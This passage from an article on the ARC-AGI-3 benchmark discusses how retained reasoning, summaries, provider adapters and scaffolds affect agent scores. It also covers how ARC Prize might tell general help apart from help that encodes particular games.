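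The exact shares are uncertain. Lencevicius replaced one run on the game FT09 after a technical failure, and the score fell from 71.4 to 18.1. If the original run counted, the share for retained reasoning would drop from 57% to 35%. Two runs of the Standard setup on that game scored 58.2 and 18.1. Lencevicius also chose games with a large published gap, so the average gap over all games is probably smaller.

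A separate experiment by Lencevicius shows why lost messages can matter so much. In each task, a small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, saw a fact early and later had to choose it from ten options, after the original message had dropped out of view. The model was always right when it could look the fact up again, but was right 7.5% of the time when it couldn't, about the same as guessing. Puzzle games fall between these two cases, because an agent that forgets a rule can usually work it out again by experimenting, but every experiment counts as an action and lowers its RHAE.

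These results come from a different model, so they cannot directly explain Astra's scores, but one of Astra's own results supports the same conclusion. TNW reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". If the model wrote little or no private reasoning in that run, it had little to retain, and something else in the setup, such as the summaries, must explain most of its success.

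If this holds for other models, ARC Prize could settle part of the dispute by adding summaries to the Standard setup. Any company's model can write a summary, so the setup would still treat every model alike. Retained reasoning is harder to standardise because each company stores it in its own format.

### General help and game-specific help

Chollet's rule depends on distinguishing help that works on any game from help that encodes particular games. Developers can check this by measuring how much a feature raises the score on the public games and then on hidden games they have never seen. Help that encodes the public games should lose its effect on the hidden ones, while general help should keep most of it.

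The Provider Adapter counts as general help by this test. At maximum reasoning effort, it raised Astra's score on the hidden games from 62.7% to 98.6%. OpenAI's developers could not have built knowledge of those games into the adapter unless the games had leaked. The July result for GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence because it comes only from public games, although OpenAI had developed both settings for its ordinary products.

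A third kind of help describes what games of this type have in common, and testing on hidden games cannot detect it. A prompt could advise the agent to try each key once, look for an energy bar and expect later levels to combine earlier rules. This advice would also help on hidden games, but part of the agent's score would then come from the prompt writer's knowledge. ARC Prize therefore needs a written rule against such advice, and someone has to judge each case.

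Those judgments can be difficult. In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv started a discussion about whether the software company Symbolica had built its scaffold for the benchmark. According to lairv, the scaffold's developers said it was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was entirely specific to ARC-AGI-3 and told readers to look at the prompts. A reader can check such prompts by asking whether they would still make sense if the agent had to learn unfamiliar office software.

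The Duck, a scaffold by Tufa Labs that won a prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, is a more borderline case. Lencevicius describes a structured note that it carries from turn to turn, with sections for the world, the goal, the available actions and open questions. These headings would suit almost any unfamiliar environment, but they also give the agent a hint that it has to find out the goal. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs tried to keep the scaffold generic and credits the gains mostly to better models and the use of images.

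A model can also write the game-specific help. Bedi (2026), in *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, reports that gemini-3.7-flash scored 96.42 on the public games after learning from manuals written by a GPT-5.6 agent. Agents could share manuals about anything, but these manuals describe the games in the test. The score is a fair measure of how well a model uses written instructions, but it is no better a measure of learning on first contact than if a person had written the manuals.

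Continual Harness, the scaffold that sethkarten also tested on Pokémon games, has the model write its own memories, reusable skills and prompt improvements while it plays. In the Pokémon tests, the model started with no memories or hand-made tools. If it also starts each ARC-AGI-3 game that way, all its information about the game comes from its own play, and the scaffold's help is general. If the model could keep its notes and replay the same game, the notes would become game-specific help.

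Rodionov's simplest agent is harder to classify. It has ordinary coding tools but receives no rules or solutions for any particular game. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, it finished every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The same model scored 13.3% on those games in the official setup. The tools may account for nearly all of that difference, but the model was released after the games and may have recognised some of them. Rodionov has not tested the agent on hidden games and claims only that it has mastered the public set.
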